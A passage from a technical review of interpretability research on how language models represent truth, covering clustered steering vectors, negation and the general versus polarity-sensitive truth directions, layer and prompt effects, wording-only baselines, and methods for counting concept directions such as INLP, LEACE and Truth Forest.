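| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Judge | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Judge | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Classifier | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Judge | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

Clustering did better than Linear-AcT in every row, although for Gemma the difference is within the error margins. These results don't show how much clustering improves on a single mean difference vector, because Linear-AcT is already more flexible than that. A run with one cluster per class would have shown this. Clustering also made all three models slightly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text than Linear-AcT did, so stronger steering may explain part of its advantage.

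### Other explanations for clusters

K-means returns $k$ clusters from any data, including a single featureless cloud. Take a noisy, undivided concept with $S = 1$ and $E = 3$, and let a third of the noise lie along one dimension while the rest is spread thinly over many others. With $k = 2$, k-means cuts the cloud in half across the noisiest dimension. The average of each half is then the shared part $s$ plus or minus 0.80 along that dimension, because 0.80 is how far a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 lies from its middle on average. The cosine between the two averages is

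$$\frac{1 - 0.80^2}{1 + 0.80^2} \approx 0.22$$

Someone who saw only that number might report two nearly unrelated directions, even though the data contain one concept.

Clusters can also be real but follow the topic. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that activations group mainly by task and secondarily by whether the answer is right. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided questions about images into four groups by meaning, plotted the difference vectors, and found the groups well separated. They took this as a sign that truth vectors vary with context. They may be right, but sorting the questions by meaning made the groups follow topic, so the plot can't show that the vectors would have formed those groups on their own.

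Phrasing might also explain the clusters. Abdullaev and colleagues labeled ten clusters of harmful requests by hand, with names such as "Theft & fraud planning" and "Deception & misinformation". All the sample requests in the fraud cluster start with "Outline a", and all those in the misinformation cluster start with "Write a", so these clusters may reflect the opening words as much as the kind of harm.

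Subtracting false answers from true ones removes the wording of the question but not the wording of the answers, which in TruthfulQA helps predict whether an answer is true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without using the question, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 69 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the negation count lowered accuracy to 62.5 percent. Many true answers deny a myth, so k-means could separate questions whose true answer contains a "not" from questions whose true answer states a different fact.

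Better steering also doesn't settle whether truthfulness is one concept or several, because a method with more vectors has more ways to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues use up to 72 vectors, from three clusters with 24 heads each. Their full method didn't change the model's overall output more than the single vector did, with a KL divergence (a standard measure of the change) of 0.24 against 0.27. But three sets of probes give more chances to find useful heads, and choosing heads well matters a lot. In *REAL*, a better choice of which parts of the model to steer, and how strongly, improved truthfulness steering by an average of 20 percent over Inference-Time Intervention, the 2023 method behind the single-vector rows in the LLaMA-7B table.

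A newer clustering method has the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, cluster true and false activations separately, pair the clusters one to one, and choose one of the resulting directions for each input. On TruthfulQA, the two versions of their method raised the combined score by an average of 34 and 28 percent across six models, compared with 16 percent for Inference-Time Intervention. But a method without clusters, which applies the same projections to every input, scored highest on two of the six. And on Llama 2 7B, the version with the larger average gain left the share of true answers almost unchanged, at 93 percent compared with 94 without steering. The whole gain came from the share of informative answers, which rose from 63 to 85 percent. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the clusters correspond to confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, but a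 model could use all three styles of answering with a single concept of truth.

They also tried choosing the number of clusters automatically with the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the next one. If the benefit came from natural clusters, picking the best-separated grouping should help, but it lowered the combined score on all six models compared with a similar method that used a fixed number. This isn't conclusive, because the automatic version also allowed different numbers of true and false clusters. On Llama 2 7B, the score peaked at five or six clusters, and six was the most they tried. The number of clusters looks more like a setting to tune than a count of concepts.

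### Four checks on a clustering

Four checks would help to separate these explanations, and neither Wang, Chen and colleagues nor Abdullaev and colleagues ran any of them.

One can check whether the clusters are stable by drawing a new sample of questions, clustering again, and seeing whether the questions that appear in both samples still end up together. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, does something similar for single steering vectors. Wang, Li and colleagues ran k-means from ten starting positions, but always on the same data, which protects only against a bad one. In the 40-question version of Adaptive Activation Steering, some clusters had just one or two questions, so they are unlikely to be stable. Even stable clusters may not be separate groups, because k-means will split a single long cloud of points in about the same place every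 time.

One check for clusters is to run k-means on both the real difference vectors and simulated points drawn from a single Gaussian with the same mean and spread. In the single-cloud example, splitting the cloud in two reduces the total squared distance by 21 percent, so splitting the real data would have to reduce it by more than that to suggest two clusters. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a rough version of this check, which compares steering vectors for different languages with random vectors. Only the language vectors formed an organized hierarchy. But the random vectors spread evenly in all directions, unlike real activations, so almost any real data would look structured next to them.

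The easiest way to find out what the clusters contributed in Adaptive Activation Steering is to assign the questions at random to three groups of the same sizes as the clusters, keep everything else the same, and steer again. If the score stays near 40, the gain came from having more vectors. If it falls back to about 28, the grouping matters. The paper's random steering baseline, which scored 23.7, doesn't test the grouping because it uses a random direction.

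**Own cluster against another.** Researchers can steer held-out questions with the vector of their own cluster, then with the vector of a different one. If the clusters are separate concepts, the questions' own vector should work better. But if researchers use the held-out questions' difference vectors to assign them to clusters, the check passes even when those vectors form a single cloud. In the example above, held-out difference vectors have an average position of 1.28 along their own cluster's direction and 0.28 along the other's, although there is only one concept. Researchers therefore have to assign clusters from the question alone, which is also all that a deployed system would have.

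Even if the clusters passed all four tests, topic or phrasing could still explain them, and ruling those out depends on the choice of data. Namjoo and colleagues removed pairs from TruthfulQA until their six features barely separated true answers from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.528. That left 476 questions, enough to repeat the clustering. Marks and Tegmark's plain factual statements are another option, because *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicts truth little better than guessing on most of their datasets.

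## Negated statements and the second truth direction

Marks and Tegmark's factual statements come in separate datasets, each with one topic and one sentence pattern. Probes trained on one dataset often work on another. In LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, some probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly labeled more than 95 percent of statements about Spanish vocabulary. But adding "not" to the statements can make a probe fail. At layer 12 of the 13B model, true and false statements about cities separate along one direction, and their negations separate along a nearly perpendicular one.

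Language models can appear to have two concepts of truth, one for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. Later experiments suggest that much of this division comes from the choice of training sentences and layer.

### How probes fail on negations

Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the uniformity requirement, had found the problem earlier that year in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that uses a small neural network as the probe. They trained it on activations from late layers of Meta's LLaMA 30b, using affirmative statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, then tested it on scientific facts it had not seen. Accuracy was 81 to 83 percent, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. This is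 below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing, so the probe tended to get negations backwards.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the affirmative facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that only correlates with truth in the training data, and listed eleven candidates, including "true and contains no negation". That candidate doesn't fit the numbers well, because a probe for it would label every negated statement false and so be right about 50 percent of the time, not 37 percent.

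Their second training set was also less helpful than it looks. The seven affirmative datasets contain about 16,000 statements, so negated statements made up only 3 percent of the set. It also included the affirmative original of each negated test sentence, with the opposite label. A probe that partly memorized the originals would misclassify their negations. The first test avoids this problem because its probe was not trained on the facts in any form.

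Marks and Tegmark suggested a better candidate, "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated, so a probe for association correctly gives "Beijing is in China" a high score, but it also wrongly gives "Beijing is not in China" a high score. Text probability behaves similarly. In LLaMA-2-70B, the probability of a statement has a correlation of 0.85 with its truth for the city statements, but -0.63 for their negations, because the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

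If association is the problem, training a probe on statements together with their negations should help, since association then predicts truth in one half of the data and falsehood in the other. Marks and Tegmark trained probes this way, and they did much better on negated statements about Spanish words, a topic missing from the training data.

### Four points in a plane

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a model of the activations. They used statements on six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version, and read layer 12 of Meta's LLaMA3-8B at the final full stop. They approximated each activation as

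$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and -1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Together, $t_G$ and $t_P$ minimize the squared error of the approximation.

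The product $\tau p$ is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is not in Australia" is true and negated, so its product is -1, the same as for "Paris is in Australia". Position along $t_P$ therefore reflects whether the city is in the country, which is close to Marks and Tegmark's "close association".

Assume that $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, with lengths $g$ and $h$. Each kind of statement then has its own point in a plane. The last two columns show the scores from a mean-difference probe trained only on affirmative statements, whose direction is $(g, h)$. This direction is not rescaled to length 1, which doesn't affect the order of the scores.

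| Statement | Position | Score if $g=1$, $h=2$ | Score if $g=2$, $h=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | $(g, h)$ | 5 | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | $(-g, -h)$ | -5 | -5 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | $(g, -h)$ | -3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | $(-g, h)$ | 3 | -3 |

The probe works equally well on affirmative statements in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from its accuracy there. On negations it is backwards when $h$ is larger and correct when $g$ is larger. If the two lengths are equal, all negated statements score 0 and the probe is no better than guessing. In general, it keeps this fraction of its gap on negated statements:

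$$\frac{g^2 - h^2}{g^2 + h^2}$$

This is also the cosine similarity between the mean difference vectors of the two kinds of statement. It matches the earlier formula for two subdomains whose specific parts point in opposite directions, with $S = g^2$ and $C = h^2$.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem. The mean difference is $(2g, 2h)$ for affirmative statements and $(2g, -2h)$ for negated ones, and the average of the two is $(2g, 0)$. The part along $t_P$ cancels, so the probe works on both. With only 3 percent negated statements, the part along $t_P$ shrinks by 7 percent, which may help explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's additional data made so little difference. This estimate is rough, because their neural network could have learned more from those examples than a mean-difference probe can.

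Bürger and colleagues tested each direction on topics left out of the training data. $t_G$ was accurate for both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ was accurate for affirmative ones and wrong about nearly all negated ones. A lie detector they built on $t_G$ reached 94 percent accuracy on new topics, as did logistic regression trained on the same balanced data. The detector did better than logistic regression on harder material, scoring 75 percent against 70 on statements joined by "and" or "or". On 104 replies from role-played scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding termites from a buyer, it scored 95 percent against 79.

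A model's activations need not contain a direction like $t_G$. Suppose they recorded only whether the city and country belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". True statements would then sit at two opposite corners of a square and false ones at the other two, so no straight line could separate true from false. If a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements succeeds, the model must have already combined the two facts.

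However, the four points don't settle whether there is one concept or two. If $g = h$, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives an equally good description, in which affirmative statements vary only along one axis and negated statements only along the other. $t_G$ would then be the sum of two unrelated truth signals, like the pooled probe in the earlier example of cities and sycophancy. Bürger and colleagues prefer the version with a general direction because true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. This version is also supported by the fact that $t_G$ works to some extent on "and" and "or" statements that it wasn't trained on. But the plane doesn't contain everything related to truth, since true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both directions.

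Steering results are consistent with this account but don't fully test it. Marks and Tegmark steered LLaMA-2-13B to label false statements about Spanish words TRUE, where the full effect would be labeling them TRUE as confidently as it labels true statements. A mean difference vector computed from affirmative statements about cities achieved 77 percent of the full effect, and one computed from those statements and their negations achieved 85 percent. In LLaMA-2-70B, the figures were 58 and 81 percent. But all the Spanish statements were affirmative, so the experiment can't show whether the first vector pushes the model's label for a negated statement in the wrong direction.

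### How the two directions change between layers

Bürger and colleagues' analysis of the two directions in LLaMA3-8B uses a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, followed $t_G$ and $t_P$ through all 32 layers of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains:

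| Layer | Share for $t_P$ | Share for $t_G$ | Predicted cosine, affirmative vs. negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.1 | -0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 and later | shrinking | larger than $t_P$ | above 0 |

The cosines in the last column follow from the four-point model if the shares are proportional to $h^2$ and $g^2$. They are not from the paper.

The probes behave much as the model predicts. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on affirmative city statements is nearly perfect on new affirmative ones. In layers 4 to 10, its AUROC on negated statements is close to 0, so it scores the false statement above the true one in almost every pair. By the middle layers, the same training procedure produces a probe that works well on both kinds. A cosine of -0.58 is enough to produce this reversal. If the probe separates true from false affirmative statements by 6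 standard deviations, the gap on negated statements is about -3.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.007.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane found at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing, not a general property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for city statements and their negations start out opposite, become perpendicular and then align.

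A natural explanation is that the model first retrieves whether the city and the country belong together, and only later accounts for the "not". $t_P$ would then be an intermediate result rather than a second concept of truth. The AUROC near 0 on negated statements also points to association, because it requires information about the city and the country. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated), but polarity alone would give all negated statements about the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

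This explanation still needs a causal test. One could remove $t_P$ at layer 7 and see whether $t_G$ still appears in later layers, but Poulis and colleagues did not intervene on the model. The two directions together also explain less than half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about two thirds at layer 12.

The choice of layer doesn't explain every failure either. Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers. One would expect $t_G$ to dominate in these late layers, but they still found reversed answers. This may be partly because LLaMA 30b belongs to an older generation of models.

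### More capable models

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame the failures on the models rather than the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of Bürger and colleagues' six topics, then tested them on negated statements about the same topic. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. In all but the weakest models, the four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results, which supports the view that the results depend more on the model than on the kind of probe. To check that probes don't create a truth direction by themselves, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random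 numbers. AUROCs on one topic fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

But Bao and colleagues read each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements separate most clearly relative to the variation within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, these were layers 12 and 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found $t_P$ and $t_G$ to be equally strong. The four-point model predicts an AUROC near 0.5 there, so small differences between topics would determine whether each one falls above or below 0.5. Success on four of six topics is therefore unsurprising. Larger models may represent truth more consistently, or they may have processed the negation by the chosen layer. Repeating the test at every layer of every model would distinguish between these explanations.

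### Arithmetic, counting and instructions

Negation changes a sentence only slightly. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that take more work to verify, such as "(37 + 15) - 4 = 48".

Probes detect truth in arithmetic in much later layers than in simple facts. At layer 12, a probe trained on sums with one operation has an AUROC of only about 0.65 on new sums of the same kind, so there is little arithmetic truth signal to compare with geography at that layer. At layer 25, the one-operation probe works on arithmetic and also transfers to facts about cities, including negated ones, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

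Transfer to harder sums is worse, with a probe trained on two operations scoring below 0.65 on three. This is weak evidence of separate concepts, because an 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to verify "(37 + 15)/(12 - 8) = 13" before writing anything down. If it can't, the probe has no judgment of truth to detect. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could do the sums.

Counting gives better evidence of a division. A probe trained on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" has an AUROC of 0.82, so some information about their truth is readable. A probe trained on the same kind of statement with only two cities gets 0.57 when transferred to the longer lists. These scores correspond to gaps between true and false statements of about 1.3 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the transferred probe has only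 about a fifth of the gap. Its performance drops as soon as the list has three cities, perhaps because a model can check two cities one by one without counting. However, Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the wording, so part of the 0.82 could come from cues in the sentences.

The prompt also changes the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the probe directions from the two prompts are almost perpendicular. Judging by that angle alone, we would conclude that the model has two concepts of truth for the same sentences.

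The cause seems to be the cue "Answer:", not the question. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed the cue, the direction closely matched the one from bare statements. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Directions from differently worded questions also closely matched one another, whether the model was asked to answer "True" or "False" or to answer "Yes" or "No". After the cue, the probe may detect the answer the model is about to give, whereas after a bare statement it may detect something about the statement itself. This would fit Marks and Tegmark's finding that separate groups of activations encode the end of the statement and the coming answer word.

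In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the instructed prompts also improved transfer from arithmetic to city facts. The average AUROC rose from 0.96 to 1.0 for one-operation sums and from a weak result to 0.96 for two-operation sums. Transfer to the counting tasks stayed low with every prompt. In the two Gemma models that Poulis and colleagues tested, instructions mainly helped transfer from counting to simple facts, so the effect of a prompt may differ between model families.

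### What wording alone can do

A reversed ranking doesn't have to come from the model. In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* compared Marks and Tegmark's probes with classifiers that use only a statement's words and letter sequences, not activations. Each classifier was trained on the same dataset as the corresponding probe. The table shows accuracies; guessing would score 0.50.

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
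|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The 0.35 score comes from memorization. The negated dataset repeats every city-country pair from the original with "not" inserted and the label reversed, so a classifier that has memorized some of the pairs misclassifies them in the test. A simpler linear classifier memorized little and scored 0.47. Wording is even more misleading in the number comparisons. A statement that starts with "ninety" and ends with "fifty" is true with "larger than" in between and false with "smaller than", so a classifier that learned these wording patterns from one dataset misclassifies every statement in the other.

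The 70B model's score of 0.37 on negated cities is no evidence of a reversed truth direction, because a classifier with no information about geography scores about as low. The same applies to the 13B model's 0.07 on "smaller than", since that probe may have learned which number is bigger. The 0.37 also complicates the idea that negation is a problem only for weaker models, since the 13B model scored 0.75 on the same test. But the probes come from different layers of models with different depths, so the difference in scores may not be due to model size.

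Memorization is unlikely to explain the reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes for this model were nearly perfect on new city statements, where the wording classifier is no better than guessing. They also stopped ranking the same negations backwards in later layers. A cleaner test would negate statements about cities that never appear in the training data.

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for a shared truth signal. Combining statements with their opposites leaves the wording classifier at chance on the new topic, while the probes label at least 96 percent of the statements correctly. So for simple facts, the apparent division depends heavily on the training data. It also depends on the layer: in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, moving from an early layer to a middle one is enough to make a probe trained only on affirmative statements work on negations. The effect of the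 prompt is harder to judge because the two nearly perpendicular directions may measure different things. The choice of training data, layer or prompt does not explain the poor transfer to counting.

Balancing affirmative and negated statements removes only one source of confusion. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. In ordinary training data, what is true and what the speaker believes nearly always coincide, much as truth and association do in affirmative sentences. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data that separates truth from confounding concepts like belief.

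## Counting directions by removing them one at a time

Affirmative and negated statements take two directions to describe, and a wider range of statements might take more. Researchers count a concept's directions in several ways, and their counts for truth range from one to at least five. Much of that variation comes from differences between the counting methods.

### Singular values of the subdomain averages

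One method stacks each subdomain's mean difference vector as a row of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values. The squared singular values show how the total squared length of the rows is divided among perpendicular directions, with the first direction accounting for the largest possible share.

Take four subdomains with mean difference vectors $s + c_k$, where $s$ and the four $c_k$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The dot product of a row with itself is 2, and with any other row it is 1. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the table of these products:

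$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1&1\\1&2&1&1\\1&1&2&1\\1&1&1&2\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; 5,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1$$

The first direction accounts for 5 of the total 8, or 62.5 percent. The effective rank summarizes the list in one number, the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares. Here it is $8^2/(25+1+1+1)$, or about 2.3.

| Four subdomains | Squared singular values | First share | Rank | Effective rank |
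|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part only | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Shared and specific parts of equal length | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 62.5% | 4 | 2.3 |
| Specific parts only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| Shared part only, 25 noisy examples each ($E = 3$) | 4.12, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 92% | 4 | 1.2 |

Plain rank is useless on real data because a little leftover noise raises it to the number of subdomains, as the last row shows. Effective rank is less sensitive to noise, but it also grows with the number of subdomains. With 16 subdomains and the same equal parts, it is 3.4 instead of 2.3.

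A large first singular value doesn't guarantee a shared direction either. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) computed singular values from the difference vectors of individual pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model. When the pairs mixed affirmative and negated statements, the first direction had a cosine of 0.96 with $t_P$, the direction that reverses under negation, and 0.16 with $t_G$, the direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements. The four-point model predicts this whenever $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$.

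Vicidomini also compared the first singular direction with a logistic regression probe. On 45 pairs of common facts, the singular direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the probe 0.989. On a mixture of TruthfulQA and CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts, the AUROCs were 0.638 and 0.841. Vicidomini concludes that truth needs more dimensions when the material is mixed, but the probe also uses a single direction, so its 0.841 shows that one direction can do much better on the mixture than the first singular direction does. The gap between the two methods also depends on where the researcher reads the activation. Across six models, it averaged 0.094 at a final full stop and 0.016 at the answer word.

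### Iterative nullspace projection

A more common method removes directions until no probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced it as iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

1. Train a linear probe for the label and call its direction $w$.
2. Remove each activation's component along that direction, which turns $x$ into $x - (w \cdot x)\,w$.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

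The number of rounds is then the number of directions. Ravfogel and colleagues designed INLP to hide information such as gender, and this count was a by-product. After they ran 35 rounds on word vectors (lists of numbers that each represent one word), a linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent. A small neural network still reached 85 percent. They wrote that gender is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

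Their labels suggest a much smaller number of directions. They had picked the masculine and feminine words by position along one direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", so a single number per word determines its label. Later probes presumably succeeded because other directions correlate with that one. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection removing the difference between the group averages hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did.

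Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give a toy example of correlated concepts in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The verb then reveals the grammatical number, so a method that removes all information about number must also remove information about which verb it is. Similarly, if most false statements in a dataset are about rare cities, some rounds of INLP may remove directions for rarity that are then counted as directions for truth.

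### Erasing in one step

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear probes fail. No linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all the groups have the same average activation. With two groups, it is enough to close the gap along one vector, the mean difference vector $\delta$. LEACE does this with the smallest possible change to the activations:

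$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in an activation vary together. The fraction estimates how far an activation lies toward one group, after correcting for that variation. The formula subtracts $\delta$ times this fraction.

Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP on 18 parts of speech in Google's BERT model. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17. But that number reflects the number of labels, because 18 averages can differ along at most 17 independent directions. For a label with two values, such as true and false, LEACE never removes more than one direction, even if the model represents truth as several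 concepts.

Suppose two subdomains have mean difference vectors $s + c_1$ and $s + c_2$, again with parts of length 1. The pooled mean difference is $s + (c_1 + c_2)/2$. Removing it leaves a difference of $(c_1 - c_2)/2$ between true and false in the first subdomain, and the exact opposite in the second. A pooled probe fails because these differences cancel. But a probe trained on one subdomain can still use half of the original gap, so an AUROC of 0.998 falls only to 0.92.

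Erasing the pooled label and then training a probe in each subdomain is therefore a better test for division than counting erased directions, but it requires the same share of true statements in every subdomain. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of associated labels on images, such as a diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube. It proves that erasing one such label across the whole dataset either destroys the linear signal for the other or leaves the erased label readable within groups. If most geography statements were true and most arithmetic statements false, the test could therefore make a single concept of truth look like several.

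### Truth Forest

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, were among the first to use several perpendicular directions for truth. In each attention head of LLaMA-7B, they trained probes one after another on TruthfulQA answers, penalizing each for overlap with earlier ones. They then steered the model with a weighted sum of the probes' directions. The table shows results averaged over several steering strengths and numbers of heads. They did not test five directions.

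| Directions | True answers (%) | True × informative (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 20.7 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 51.3 | 38.4 | 22.0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 52.7 | 41.1 | 23.2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 38.6 | 23.7 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 51.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 0.44 |

The combined score peaks at three directions, but multiple-choice accuracy is still rising at six. The KL divergence also rises with each added direction, so using more directions makes the intervention stronger, which could by itself raise the share of true answers.

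The weights make it even harder to treat the three directions as three separate truth concepts. Truth Forest weights direction $k$ by $e^{-k}$, so the second counts 37 percent as much as the first and the third 14 percent. If the directions are perpendicular, their weighted sum has a cosine of at least 0.93 with the first direction, no matter how many there are. Truth Forest therefore steers each head mostly along one direction.

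Most of the gain from Chen and colleagues' method came from training the probes on activations from random points in the answers instead of only the last token. That change alone raised the combined score from 29.6 to 49.7, and adding the perpendicular directions raised it to 50.2.

### Cones of truth directions

Probes find directions from which a label can be read. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues instead looked for directions that change a model's answers in *From Directions to Cones* (2025). They adapted a method that Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues introduced for refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025).

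They gave each model short statements about cities, chemical elements and animals and made it answer Yes or No. A search by gradient descent then looked for vectors that met three conditions:

- Adding the vector while the model reads a false statement makes it answer Yes.
- Removing the activations' component along the vector while it reads a true statement makes it answer No.
- Removing that component barely changes the model's replies to unrelated instructions. The limit was a KL divergence of 0.1.

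They searched for sets of up to five perpendicular vectors such that every mixture with positive weights would work too. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. To test a cone, they drew 64 random mixtures and measured how often removal turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. These are the average switching rates in percent:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
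| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, five-dimensional cones work nearly as well as a single direction. Yu and colleagues tried no more than five dimensions, so these results don't establish an upper limit.

In Gemma 2 9B, the first vector of each cone has a cosine of only 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference vector, and the others have cosines of around a billionth. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mean difference captures one facet of a richer structure. But two unrelated vectors in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The much smaller values for the later vectors suggest that some step in the procedure made them perpendicular to the mean difference vector. If so, those values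 are not evidence of how the model represents truth.

Five working vectors are also compatible with one truth feature. Suppose the answer depends only on an activation's position along a single direction $r$, with high positions leading to Yes. Five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with $r$. Adding any of them, or any positive mixture of them, moves the activation toward Yes. Removing one can also change the answer, because removal sets the activation's position along that vector to zero. If that position averages 10, removal lowers the position along $r$ by about 4.5 on average, which may turn a Yes into a No. Setting the position to its average instead of zero would avoid this shift.

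The conditions also don't distinguish truth from agreement. Adding a vector should produce Yes and removing it should produce No, so a vector that makes the model more inclined to say yes to anything could meet them. Yu and colleagues found similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, so the vectors are unlikely to be tied to one particular word. Asking whether a statement is false would be a better check, because the truthful answer would then be No when the statement is true.

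The five vectors also do not correspond to known subdomains. Yu and colleagues could not assign a meaning to any of them and did not test whether one matters more for cities and another for animals.

### How a change of coordinates changes the count

In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) object to treating the number of INLP rounds as a property of a concept. They are responding directly to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, in which Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained perpendicular probes until performance approached chance and concluded that physical variables "require tens of independent features".

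The objection rests on an example with two numbers. Let $S$ and $N$ be independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The label is positive when $S$ is above zero, and $N$ is irrelevant. The activation is

$$X = (S + aN,\; N)$$

If $a = 0$, the activation is $(S, N)$. The first probe uses the direction $(1, 0)$. Removing it leaves only $N$, so the next probe fails and the count is one.

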